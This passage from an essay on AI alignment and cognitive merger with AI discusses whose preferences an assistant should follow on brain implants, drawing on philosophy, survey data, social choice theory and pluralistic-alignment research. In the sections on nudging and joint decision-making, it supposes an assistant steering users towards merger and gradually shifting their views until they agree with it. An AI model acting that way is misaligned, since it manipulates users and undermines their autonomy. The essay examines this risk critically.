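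Bostrom and Ord consider four possible explanations:

- Evolution may already have found the best level. They reply that it selected for reproduction in a very different environment, not for good lives in this one.
- The change may cost more than it is worth, as converting a country to metric units might. They think these costs would be temporary and the benefits permanent.
- The risks may be too great. They answer that unexpected benefits are just as possible, and that cleverer people might prevent other disasters.
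- A greatly enhanced person might be a different person, so the change would not benefit anyone who exists now. They point out that children change profoundly as they grow up, and nobody thinks this is bad for them.

They also offer a second version, the double reversal test. In it, a poison in the water supply is about to cause mild brain damage, and a safe gene therapy would raise intelligence by just enough to cancel it out. Most people would accept the therapy. Years later the poison begins to disappear, which will leave everyone cleverer than before. Hardly anyone would add more poison to keep intelligence where it was. If the higher level is good in that case, it is hard to see why reaching it directly would be bad.

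Other philosophers doubt how much the test can show. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that Bostrom and Ord overlooked a way to meet the burden of proof, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they believe. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, goes further and argues that favouring the status quo is sometimes fully rational. On one view he defends, it can be reasonable to prefer a valuable thing that already exists to a somewhat better replacement. So someone could cherish human minds as they are without being wrong about the consequences of changing them.

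Cognitive merger is also a harder case for the test than a small rise in intelligence. Bostrom and Ord admit that their test is less conclusive about very large changes, and that it can't fully address objections of principle because it deals with consequences. Merger would also involve surgery or constant monitoring, and dependence on a company, which aren't changes in the amount of a single quality. Where merger does change the amount of one quality, such as reliance on machines, some opponents would pass the test. Someone who wants people to rely less on their phones than they do now can consistently oppose relying on machines even more.

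Status quo bias explains national differences poorly unless it is stronger in some countries than in others. Nearly everyone in both Brazil and France would presumably refuse a drug that lowered intelligence, so the test would challenge opponents in both countries equally and would not show why France has so many more of them. Their reactions to the challenge would be more informative, because opponents who are simply biased should waver when someone points out the bias, while those who value the mind as it is should not. None of the polls included the reversed question.

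## Whose preferences an AI should follow on this question

Suppose a healthy user who increasingly relies on an AI assistant to remember and plan asks it whether to get an implant that would connect them more closely. The developer has to decide beforehand whose preferences should guide the answer. The user's own wishes are the best guide when nobody else is affected, but principles that people with different values could accept work better when merging puts pressure on others. Both guides are incomplete because merging may change the person whose wishes the assistant is supposed to follow.

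### Five possible targets

#### The user's own wishes

An assistant that followed its user's preferences would help an Indian who wants a brain chip and wouldn't push one on a Briton who doesn't. The argument for this approach is autonomy. The brain belongs to the user, who usually knows more about their own life than a developer does.

A user's wishes are hard to determine. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes between what people instruct an AI to do, what they intend, and what their behaviour reveals that they prefer. Someone who tells an assistant every day to remember things for them may intend only to save time, not to lose the habit of remembering. They may also dislike the task, or be doing what their employer expects. Different goals can explain the same behaviour, so an assistant that inferred from daily use that a user wanted to merge more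 closely with AI could easily be wrong.

Correctly inferring what people want may not be enough, because people sometimes want things that harm them, through addiction, ignorance or short-sightedness. A request for a brain chip may also come from a fear of falling behind, since most Americans in Pew's survey expected that people would feel they had to get one if the chips became widespread.

#### The present preferences of all humanity

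An AI system could instead serve everyone's preferences added together. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, who reject this target, trace the technical argument for it to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that every person and the AI obey the standard axioms of expected utility theory, and that the AI prefers outcome x to outcome y whenever everyone else does. Its score for x must then be a weighted sum of everyone's scores:

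U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Harsanyi argued for weighting people's preferences equally, because someone who didn't know which person they would be should treat each possibility as equally likely.

The sum of people's gains and losses depends on how large they are, which the polls on merger don't measure. If widespread merger gave 20% of people 5 units of benefit each and left the other 80% worse off by 1 unit each, the average result would be 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = +0.2. An AI that followed the sum would favour merger even though four in five people lost by it.

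The theorem also requires people to have the same beliefs about what will happen, but they disagree about whether implants would be safe and who would control them. Many people also have preferences about how others live. Most Americans surveyed by the Sentience Institute said they would ban AI-enhanced humans. Counting these preferences in full could stop a willing adult from doing something that affects nobody else. Leaving them out requires a moral judgement about which preferences deserve to count, which can't be made by adding up preferences.

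#### Each country's majority

If an assistant followed the majority in each country, it would favour intelligence technology in Brazil and oppose it in France. It would not promote brain chips in any market YouGov polled, since none had a majority willing to consider one. Gabriel discusses a more demanding version of this idea, in which AI follows the principles of justice that a society endorses. This version is attractive because people would live under principles they accept rather than ones imposed by outsiders.

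A majority in a poll is much weaker than that kind of endorsement, and letting each country set its own rule by majority would satisfy only slightly more people than a single rule would. In the SIENNA survey, a single rule allowing intelligence technology in all 11 countries would match the views of 55% of respondents, counting each country equally. If each country followed its own larger side, the figure would rise only to 61%, because most of the disagreement is within countries.

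Gabriel also gives three reasons why domestic principles aren't enough. Some societies support oppressive practices. Groups with decent but different principles still come into conflict. And advanced AI may be hard to divide by country, much as the internet has kept common design features despite governments' efforts to change it locally.

#### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should begin from humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, meaning what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. The AI would act where these wishes agree. He gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he doesn't know that the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his decision but not his deeper wish, which Yudkowsky calls his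 volition.

The AI Yudkowsky proposed would be more cautious when people's improved wishes are hard to predict (spread), contradict themselves (muddle), or would be hard to explain to the person today (distance). Merger seems to involve a lot of all three. People's answers change with the wording, some want a chip while expecting chips to harm society, and the wishes of a merged mind might make little sense to an unmerged one. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to be slow to act on a "yes" and quick to heed a "no", so it would probably leave merger open as an option and intervene mainly to prevent steps people would predictably regret. But he had doubts about building these rules into the starting design, so this is a guess.

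The attraction is that people would not be stuck with their present mistakes. But nobody knows how to calculate such wishes, and a user could not check an AI's claim to have done so. Yudkowsky accepts that it is dangerous for humans to make such claims about each other. He writes that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because people are too inclined to meddle in others' lives for their own good. He thinks a powerful AI needs different precautions.

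When the question is whether to merge with AI, the imagined person who judges it already has an enhanced mind, because Yudkowsky counts thinking with more neurons or computing power as part of "thinking faster". Their approval might not show that enhancement is wise, since enhanced people may simply like being enhanced.

#### Principles that people with different values could accept

Gabriel expects reasonable people to keep disagreeing about values, so he looks for principles for AI that they could all consider fair. One possibility is an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principle for different reasons. For example, some people support human rights because they think life is sacred, and others because they think rights promote welfare. A right against bodily interference would rule out forcing people to get implants that merge them with AI.

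Another possibility is John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. People who didn't know whether they would be merged, too poor to merge or opposed to merging would probably want safety, human control and limits on inequality. Gabriel suggests people behind the veil might even insist that AI bring the greatest benefit to the worst off.

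Later work develops this approach. In *A matter of principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue that telling an AI to follow human intentions, or to be helpful, honest and harmless, gives it too little guidance. They present alignment as treating people's claims fairly. With merger, one person might claim the freedom to have an implant while a colleague claims the right to keep a job without one. In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin suggest that impartial deliberation could identify suitable principles.

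People who agree on a principle may still disagree about what it requires. Gabriel cites a review of 84 AI ethics documents that found convergence on five principles, including justice and privacy, but substantial disagreement about their meaning. The documents underrepresented Africa and South and Central America, which surveys on merger have also neglected. A Brazilian and a German could both endorse fairness, but one might think it requires subsidised implants and the other a ban on using them at work.

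### Why approval afterwards does not settle the matter

If merging changes what people value, their being glad afterward doesn't show that the AI was right to help them. In that case, a developer can't use their later satisfaction to avoid choosing among these targets.

Paul (2019), a philosopher at Yale, imagines Dracula inviting someone to become a vampire. A person could learn everything humans know about vampires and still not know what it is like to be one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that a transformative experience teaches a person something they could not have learned otherwise and alters their core preferences or goals. Paul's main real-life example is becoming a parent. Cognitive merger could be another, particularly if it changed how someone makes decisions. Psychologists have found that people regard moral character and personality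 as the most central parts of the self, so a device that only improved memory might be less transformative.

In standard decision theory, a person evaluates a choice by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Paul argues that people facing a transformative experience can't do this in the usual way, because they don't know how valuable the outcome would be to them. Some philosophers reply that these people can ask others who have had the experience. If everyone who looks into a mysterious box is pleased by it, looking is reasonable even if nobody can describe what is inside.

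However, other people's experience may not apply. The philosopher Sarah Moss gives the example of childbirth. Even if half of all mothers call it miraculous, a woman can't assume she has a 50% chance of feeling the same if she may belong to a group in which only 10% do. Nearly everyone with an implanted brain-computer interface today is paralysed or has lost their speech. Hearing how much it has improved their lives is little help in predicting what it would do for someone who can already move and talk.

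#### The test of being glad

The same problem affects a popular test for nudges, which steer people's choices without removing any options. Under the "as judged by themselves" test, a nudge is legitimate if the person would approve of it afterwards, with good information and time to reflect. An assistant that nudged its users towards merger could pass this test by changing them so that they approved of it.

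Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, illustrates this with someone who prefers to remain childless. The government nudges them into adopting, they come to love the child, and they are glad of the nudge. The nudge passes the test, even though the government pushed them towards something they did not want and knew that doing so would change their wishes. Pettigrew thinks that asking people both before and after would not solve the problem. For merger, the "before" answer may already reflect years of encouragement from an assistant.

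Paul and Sunstein (2025) conclude in *As Judged by Themselves* that the test may give no single answer to a transformative choice, because people could be happy either way. Someone who merges with AI may be glad they did, but might have been equally glad to have refused. Paul and Sunstein suggest that comparing how well each life goes might settle some cases, although the two kinds of life may be hard to compare.

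Pettigrew's own approach takes a weighted average of a person's values at different times. As a simplified example with two selves, suppose someone now rates merging at 3 out of 10 and staying as they are at 7. After merging they would rate their life at 9, and after refusing they would still rate it at 7. If the present self has weight w and the future self has weight 1 − w, merging scores 3w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 6w and refusing scores 7, so merging is better only if w is less than 1/3.

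This makes the disagreement precise but does not determine what w should be. Paul also objects that the approach treats a person's future self like a stranger, and that scores from such different selves may not be comparable. In the example, if the merged person's 9 equalled only 6 on the original scale, merging would score 6 − 3w and lose for any value of w.

#### Getting used to less

People may also approve of something because they have lowered their expectations. Economists and philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that adjust to what is available. Gabriel cites Amartya Sen's observation that people who have lived with misfortune and little hope may accept deprivation more easily than people from better circumstances. Their contentment is therefore poor evidence that they have what they deserve.

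People can adapt their preferences to what seems possible, whether or not they have merged with AI. Those who can no longer plan a day without an AI system may say they don't miss planning on their own, because they have stopped imagining that they could. People without implants may be content with poor memories for the same reason. Calling a preference adaptive therefore doesn't show which life is better. It would be sensible to check whether someone had real alternatives and could still change course. A merged person might not be able to if the device were hard to remove.

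Gradual merger is harder to check because there may be no moment when the person decides to merge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how love can transform people through small steps, such as a smile, a coffee and a dinner, none of which is transformative by itself. Similarly, someone could start by asking a chatbot for reminders and end up relying on it for most decisions without ever choosing to merge.

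### When a person and an AI decide together

After a close merger, it may be unclear whether a wish came from the person or the system. An assistant trained to follow that wish could be following its own earlier suggestions. Suppose each conversation moves a person's view 5% of the remaining distance towards what the assistant recommends. After 50 conversations, the original view would make up 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, of the person's current view. The assistant would closely match the person's preferences, mainly because the person had come to agree with it.

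Giving the AI part a vote on these grounds would be a mistake. Its recommendations reflect its developer's choices and training data, so counting them alongside the person's wishes would give a company influence over millions of users' private decisions. Treating the recommendations as advice is safer, provided the person can still reject them.

Switching the system off and asking again would reveal the wishes of someone who uses a chatbot occasionally. But a person who relies on the system to remember and reason might be confused without it, and their answer could be less authentic. Another option is to ask for written wishes before the merger, but the person may later reject them. Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist, due to inherit a fortune, who tells his wife to think of him as no longer existing if he loses his ideals. A user could similarly instruct an AI to disconnect them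 if they ever came to oppose disconnection. Obeying would protect the earlier person from a change they feared, but it would override someone who is alive and objecting.

Instructions a person gives beforehand could reasonably require a pause, independent advice and a second request before any irreversible step. There is less justification for letting those instructions control the rest of the person's life.

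#### People who do not exist yet

Future people, some of whom may be enhanced, will also live with the results. Gabriel points out that following present preferences protects them only as far as people today care about them, and that people may care less about those in the distant future. He thinks future people's interests should count in their own right.

Future people's interests are a more useful guide than their approval. Whether or not humanity merges with AI, future people may be glad of the outcome, but they would be different people in each case. Counting votes from an imagined enhanced population would assume the answer in advance, and a large enough population would outvote everyone alive today.

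Yudkowsky would more readily let people's distant future selves warn against mistakes than demand particular actions. He thinks an 80% chance that those future selves would greatly value cheesecake, for reasons nobody now understands, would justify preserving cheesecake but not filling everyone's life with it. The same reasoning supports keeping both merged and unmerged lives possible, so that future people of either kind could choose between them.

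### When national disagreement matters

If merging with AI affected only the user, people in different countries would not need to agree about it. The principle that adults may act as they wish unless they harm others would leave the choice to individuals, with protection against fraud and unsafe devices. An AI assistant could then give Indians and Britons the same information and let them decide differently. Many people seem to distinguish between refusing an enhancement for themselves and forbidding it to others. In the American experiment by Immordino and colleagues, most of those who would never adopt an enhancement did not want to forbid others from doing so.

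Suppose two workers are competing for a promotion, and the risk and discomfort of an implant amount to a loss of 1 unit for whoever gets one. If only one worker gets an implant, that worker gains 3 units from the promotion, for a net gain of 2, and the other loses 3. Each worker is better off getting an implant whatever the other does. If the other has none, getting one means ending up at 2 instead of 0, and if the other has one, it means −1 instead of −3. But if both get implants, neither gains an advantage and both end up at −1. An AI that faithfully served each worker's wishes would help them reach this result, which both consider worse than having no implants.

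A shared rule could prevent workers from being pressured into enhancement, but people in different countries disagree about whether employers should be allowed to require it. In the SIENNA survey, 78% of South Africans would let some employers do so, compared with 27% of Dutch people. Different national rules might work for hospitals or police forces, which hire locally. They would work less well for programmers who compete for the same jobs online, because permissive rules in one country could put pressure on workers in a stricter one.

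Unequal power is another reason for shared rules, since people who could afford merger might gain lasting advantages over those who couldn't. People agree more on how to address this. Prudhomme and colleagues found that 61% of respondents across the 11 countries would offer people on low salaries financial help to use enhancement technology, while 36% disagreed. But subsidies address only unequal access. They would not help people who refuse implants on principle, and could put more pressure on them by making implants more common.

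Irreversible change matters because it removes people's later choices, including those of people who were never asked. Supporters of intelligence technology in the SIENNA survey were almost evenly divided over whether it should be reversible or permanent. This disagreement is easier to handle than the one about employers. If devices are reversible, people who want permanent merger can still keep theirs. Requiring reversibility where it is technically possible would therefore burden them much less than requiring permanence would burden the other side, who could not undo a merger they regretted.

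Merging with AI can change from a private choice into a collective one as it spreads. A few hundred healthy people with implants might affect hardly anyone else, but if half the workforce had them, schools and employers might start to assume that everyone did. Demand alone would not show when that had happened. Immordino and colleagues found that most Americans who would adopt an enhancement still favoured strict regulation, so willingness to buy one does not imply support for an open market.

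### The case against following preferences at all

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target for alignment, even when an AI serves only one person. They see preferences as the product of deeper values and reasons, and think that reducing them to a single score loses much of what matters. For example, people who refuse an implant need different help depending on whether they value independence, fear surgery or can't compare the life it offers with the one they have.

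Common models of choice hide such differences. One of them assumes that the probability of choosing option c rises with its expected utility:

P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)])

Here β measures how consistently a person picks the better option. Under this model, refusing an implant implies that it probably has low utility for that person. The model has no separate way to represent someone who finds life with the implant and life without it incomparable. It also has difficulty representing the roughly 28% of Americans in the enhancement experiment who refused whatever the benefit. A single score can represent their refusal only by giving enhancement a value so low that no benefit on offer makes up for it, which treats a moral principle as a very strong dislike.

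The second part of the critique is that preferences change and depend on other people. An AI that serves people's current preferences may prevent legitimate change, while one that serves their future preferences may manipulate them into wanting what is easy to provide. Better information does not solve this problem, because two sets of preferences can be equally well informed. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) takes up the critique and adds that current training methods treat preferences as homogeneous and static, even within pluralist frameworks.

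Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each AI system with standards that suit its role and that the people it affects have negotiated. A general assistant would be held to the standard of a good assistant. It would admit uncertainty about what the user values, help them make an informed choice without pretending to know which option is best, and let their values develop without manipulating them. It would also refuse to help them harm others. If a user asked about an implant, it would explain the risks and alternatives without trying to steer them towards either choice.

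They argue that developers already do something like this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare an AI model's answers, and training steers the model towards the ones they rate higher. The raters usually judge whether an answer meets a standard, such as being helpful, harmless or truthful, so their ratings are evidence about that standard rather than about what they want for their own lives.

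Defenders of preferences can reply that people must still decide what makes a good assistant, and that their judgements about this look much like preferences about AI. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can answer that a judgement about a role differs from a wish about one's own life. For example, someone may want an implant and still think that an assistant shouldn't promote implants. This difference is real, but it doesn't settle whose judgements should prevail when a negotiation fails.

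Another worry is paternalism. An assistant that follows a standard may disregard what a competent adult clearly wants, and "respecting their deeper values" could become an excuse for doing so. The proposal partly guards against this by including respect for autonomy, but people in different countries may disagree about how much protection that should give.

Merger raises a more basic difficulty because the role of an assistant assumes that one party helps and another decides. A system that contributes continuously to someone's thoughts no longer fits that role, so its developers would need a different standard, perhaps closer to those for doctors or guardians, who have power over people unable to check every decision. The critique is most convincing before merger, when a separate assistant can still help someone decide whether to go further.

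### What surveys can and cannot decide

Surveys can show how many people would accept merging with AI, which uses they fear, and whether they would impose their own choice on others. They can also test whether a proposed principle has support across countries, which matters for an overlapping consensus because a rule that almost nobody in a country accepts is not a shared principle.

Gabriel stresses that what people believe does not establish what an AI ought to do, because people can be mistaken. Past societies accepted serious injustices, and present majorities may be wrong about merging with AI, whether they favor or oppose it. Surveys also cannot settle how to weigh a present person against their changed future self, or whether people not yet born should count.

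Philip Brey warned against treating SIENNA's results as answers to policy questions, but he thought they could help to refine and guide those questions. People who answer a poll have not agreed to let the result bind anyone, and most have not heard the arguments against their view.

Voting and public debate could provide more authority, because people would know they were making a decision and could challenge one another's reasons. Gabriel thinks AI systems operating nationally or internationally may need this kind of endorsement. He leaves open where such votes should take place and whether individuals or states should be represented, and that choice could decide the outcome of a vote on merger.

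## How pluralistic methods would handle the disagreement

Pluralistic alignment means designing AI systems to serve people with different values, instead of following one averaged set of values. It works well for advice about brain chips, because a Briton and an Indian can each get a useful answer without anyone deciding which of them is right. It helps much less when an AI system is asked to do something that affects everyone, such as designing an implant, because the system must either do the work or refuse.

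### Three ways to answer one question

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three forms of pluralism. To see how they differ, suppose two healthy people, one in Manchester and one in Mumbai, each ask an assistant whether they should get a brain chip.

#### Giving the range of reasonable answers

An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant share of people agree with it.

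Both users would first learn the fact that nobody sells such a chip to healthy people. They would then read the main views: that surgery is too risky for a healthy person, that implants are only for treating illness, that it is wiser to wait for long-term safety data, and that a chip could be worth having. The answer would be much the same in both cities.

It is hard to decide which views count as reasonable. One method Sorensen and colleagues suggest is to poll people and set a minimum level of support. With a minimum of 15%, wanting a chip would count as reasonable in India, where 38% would consider one, but not in Britain, where 11% would. With a minimum of 10%, it would count as reasonable in both countries, but the British figure is so close to 10% that sampling error could change the result.

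A list of views can also create false balance. A reader who sees four views side by side may think Britons are evenly divided, when 79% told YouGov they would not consider a chip. The assistant could state how much support each view has, though popularity is no evidence that an implant is safe.

Developers can already train models for this form of pluralism. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to teach it to a single small model, whereas an earlier system combined several models and needed another to summarise their answers. But in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) reviewed 70 works and found none that met their criteria and checked whether a model covers the views of a particular country or social group. An assistant's list of "reasonable" views could therefore omit common Indian ones without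 any published test revealing it.

#### Adapting to a chosen viewpoint

A steerable model answers from a viewpoint that someone specifies. If the woman in Manchester said she hates depending on companies, the assistant would focus on who repairs and updates an implant. If the man in Mumbai said he would accept some risk to think faster, it would explain what evidence he should look for first. Both answers are more useful than a general list because they start from something the user said.

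Steering an assistant toward a user's viewpoint goes wrong when the assistant guesses that viewpoint from the user's nationality. In YouGov's poll, 38% of Indian respondents would consider a brain chip, so an assistant that assumed Indians want one would be wrong about most of them. At least 46% must have refused, since no market had more than 16% unsure. Sorensen and colleagues warn that steering by broad categories can reduce people to stereotypes. They add that developers must decide which viewpoints a model should refuse to adopt.

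#### Matching the spread of opinion

A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as the population does. If 100 people in Mumbai asked it about a brain chip, about 38 would hear "yes", compared with 11 in Manchester.

An individual user would get a random answer, drawn in proportion to the survey responses. If we count unsure people as unwilling, that answer would match the user's own inclination 53% of the time in India (0.38² + 0.62²) and 80% of the time in Britain (0.11² + 0.89²). Telling everyone "no" would match more often, 62% and 89% of the time, but would be equally useless as advice. Sorensen and colleagues recommend this form of pluralism for other purposes, such as simulating a population or testing a survey before fieldwork.

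Even there, the total can be correct when the group figures are badly wrong. In an example by Wu and Bodhwani, a model swaps the opinions of two groups of equal size and still gets the overall figure exactly right. Similarly, 25% of men and 15% of women would consider a brain chip, and a model that swapped the two figures would still report 20% overall.

### How well models know what countries think

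Steering by country and matching national opinion both require a model to know what people in each country think. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of this, using GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from two international surveys. A model from the AI company Anthropic gave answers closest to opinion in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

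Asking the model to answer as someone from a particular country brought its answers closer to opinion there, but sometimes produced a caricature. About 31% of Russians said sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable, the same share as in the United States, but the model gave that response a probability of 73.9% when answering as a Russian.

More recent models still represent some countries better than others. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, compared eight models with survey answers from 66 countries and regions. They scored each question as

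score = 1 − W / (N − 1)

where N is the number of possible answers and W measures how far the model's percentages would have to shift along the answer scale to match the public's. GPT-5 had the highest average, 0.86. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.90 for the United States and 0.79 for Egypt, and did not match opinion in China especially well.

A score of 0.86 is less impressive than it sounds. On a yes-or-no question, it means the prediction is off by 14 percentage points, about half the gap between India and the United States on brain chips. A model that predicted the same 20% for every country would score 0.82 for India and 0.91 for Britain.

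Liu and colleagues found that using the local language improved the match in more than 82% of 240 comparisons, whereas translating the questions had not helped in the 2023 study. Two users in Mumbai with the same views may therefore get different answers if one asks in Hindi and the other in English.

#### A national average is not a person

In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, Wang (2026) had two small models simulate respondents to the European Social Survey, 685 from each of 30 countries. When one of the models was given only a respondent's gender, age and birth year, its average answers for each country did not correlate with the real ones (median correlation of −0.03). Adding the country's name raised the correlation to 0.52. Further details, such as education, income and politics, brought no consistent improvement.

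The models could barely distinguish one person from another within a country. The median correlation between simulated and real answers was at most 0.03, compared with 0.21 for a simple statistical model that used five demographic facts. Even for national averages, the mean of neighbouring countries' survey results was more accurate than the models' estimates, with a typical error of 6% of the answer scale instead of 18%. Larger models may do better, but Wang's result shows how an assistant could appear to know a user while mostly responding to the name of the user's country.

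Other studies also find that models predict individuals poorly. In *SocioBench* (2025), which uses survey data from more than 30 countries, models simulated individuals' answers with only 30–40% accuracy. Toubia (2025) tested "digital twins", models that imitate particular people, and found that detailed personal information helped them capture some differences between people but not each person's distinctive judgements.

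National predictions can be much better. In *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, Powdthavee and Geiger (2026) gave models facts about 125 countries and asked them to predict people's estimates of others' willingness to pay for climate action. The predictions were off by about 5 points on average, but were worse for poorer and less connected countries. *Simulating human well-being with large language models* also reports the largest errors in countries underrepresented online.

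This makes it risky to fill gaps in the polling with simulated respondents. The models' predictions are least reliable for the kinds of countries the polls have missed, such as Nigeria and Pakistan.

### Turning many preferences into one rule

A developer that wants a single rule for everyone has to combine people's preferences. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers should draw on social choice theory, the study of how groups can make decisions from individual preferences. Developers who train one model on many people's ratings already combine preferences, often without deliberately choosing a method.

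#### Counting countries or counting people

Three of YouGov's figures show how much the weights matter. If India (38%), the United States (11%) and Britain (11%) have one vote each, willingness to consider a chip averages (38 + 11 + 11) / 3 = 20%. Weighting by population, at roughly 1,450 million, 340 million and 69 million people, gives

(1,450 × 38 + 340 × 11 + 69 × 11) / 1,859 ≈ 32%

because 78% of the people in the three countries are Indian.

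However, India's 38% covers only city dwellers. With the rough estimate of 25% for the whole country, the population-weighted result falls to 22%. Correcting the sample would matter almost as much as choosing whether to give each country or each person equal weight. None of these results is a majority, so a simple vote would have the same outcome in every case.

#### Different methods, different winners

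With three or more options, the same votes can produce different results depending on how they are counted. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters. Suppose these voters are ranking what an AI research system should work on.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Cheaper implants | Safer implants | Better wearables |
| 4 | Cheaper implants | Better wearables | Safer implants |
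| 9 | Safer implants | Better wearables | Cheaper implants |
| 4 | Better wearables | Cheaper implants | Safer implants |
| 2 | Better wearables | Safer implants | Cheaper implants |

The Borda count gives two points for a first choice and one for a second. Wearables win with 25 points, ahead of safer implants (24) and cheaper implants (20). Instant-runoff voting eliminates wearables, which have the fewest first choices, and cheaper implants then beat safer ones by 12 to 11.

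A third method, ranked pairs, compares the options two at a time. Most voters prefer cheaper implants to safer ones (12 to 11), safer implants to wearables (13 to 10), and wearables to cheaper implants (15 to 8). These majorities form a circle, so the method drops the narrowest one, and safer implants win. The three methods each pick a different winner from the same votes.

Better mathematics can't remove this problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, the only method of combining rankings that meets four desirable conditions is a dictatorship, in which one person's ranking always prevails. The method must accept any set of rankings, produce a consistent order, respect unanimous preferences, and rank any two options using only people's preferences between those two.

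Some methods are also easy to distort by adding near-duplicate answers. Suppose 52% of raters prefer a cautious answer about implants and 48% prefer an encouraging one. If a developer offers two nearly identical cautious answers and counts only first choices, the cautious vote could split 26–26, and the encouraging answer would win. Conitzer and colleagues warn that standard training from human feedback can implicitly use the Borda count, which is also vulnerable to near-duplicates.

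Raters can exaggerate too. Suppose two people rate an answer 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves 3. If the third person gives it 3, the average is 5, but if they give it 0, the average drops to 4. The median is 6 either way, so it is a safer choice when companies or campaigners have a stake in the result.

#### One system for each group

Conitzer and colleagues also discuss building several AI systems, one per country or one for each group of people with similar views. The second approach fits the evidence on merger better, because most disagreement is within countries. But it could divide people unnecessarily, and systems with different goals might come into conflict.

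### Attempts to build in public input

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the public to help write a model's principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,002 US adults proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After moderation, 275 statements remained. The researchers trained one model on the resulting principles and another on Anthropic's own. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than the other in all nine categories tested and did about as well in language and mathematics.

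To choose principles, Huang and colleagues sorted participants into groups with similar votes and multiplied the groups' levels of agreement:

consensus = P(agree | group 1) × P(agree | group 2) × …

With two groups and an effective cutoff of 0.723, a statement with equal support in both needed about 85% agreement (0.85² ≈ 0.72). A statement about encouraging or discouraging brain chips would probably fail. With 17 groups, one for each market in YouGov's poll, the same cutoff would require about 98% agreement in every group. The method is good at finding common ground, but it would leave a model without guidance on the questions that divide people most.

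*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The formula offers some protection because one strongly opposed group can block a statement, but a small minority scattered across both groups can still lose every vote. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not settle how a model should weigh conflicting principles, such as respecting a user's choice and protecting the user from harm.

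#### Who gives the feedback

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) covers more of the world. It contains 8,011 conversations between 21 AI models and 1,500 English-speaking participants from 75 countries, who rated the models' answers. The models' rankings depended on who took part. One model fell seven places when the ranking included only participants in Asia, and another rose seven places when it included only those in Africa.

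No model could satisfy everyone. Even the model most popular among Americans had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when shown with three random others. Kirk and colleagues also found that letting 100 white Americans choose a model could raise average satisfaction across the population while leaving non-white people worse off. High average satisfaction therefore does not show that a choice is fair to a minority, such as the 11% of Britons who would consider a chip.

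#### Input into a company's rulebook

OpenAI publishes a rulebook for its models, the Model Spec. For *Collective alignment* (2025), the company had about 1,000 people in 19 countries rank possible answers to sensitive questions. Their preferences agreed with an AI system's interpretation of the rulebook about 80% of the time, and disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. OpenAI adopted some of the changes the results suggested and rejected or postponed others.

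About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and every participant had to read English. OpenAI did not check its final proposals with them. It accepts that no single default will suit everyone, and raises the possibility of several defaults that reflect different values.

In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) used the same project to find out why people preferred certain answers. They published about 15,000 criteria for judging answers to 986 prompts, most of them contested. In a follow-up with 982 people, scores based on these criteria predicted which answer a participant preferred a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A shorter version of the set keeps only highly rated criteria that don't conflict, so it tends to reflect the dominant views. For a question about implants, the full set would be more informative because it preserves the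 disagreement.

#### Testing models against local needs

The Collective Intelligence Project, which also runs the Global Dialogues surveys, turns public views into tests for AI models. Its *Democracy and AI* (2025) reports that about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives produced 107 criteria for political bias, with more than 70% consensus across the groups. In India, the project and its partners have collected more than 25,000 queries in 11 languages to test models on health care, farming, education and law. The user in Mumbai would probably benefit more from accurate local medical information than from a guess about what Indians think of brain chips.

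*The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework*, from the Collective Intelligence Project, describes a more direct test of pluralism. A model is given a group's answers to some questions and must predict the full spread of the group's answers to a new one. This would be a good way to test models on questions about merging with AI, if pollsters first collected people's real answers.

### What published rules say about contested questions

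The Model Spec combines the first two forms of pluralism. Hitzig and colleagues list principles from the February 2025 version, including "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". Another forbids helping with targeted manipulation of political views. Under these rules, an assistant should describe the arguments about brain chips fairly, and could write an essay for or against the chips if a user asked.

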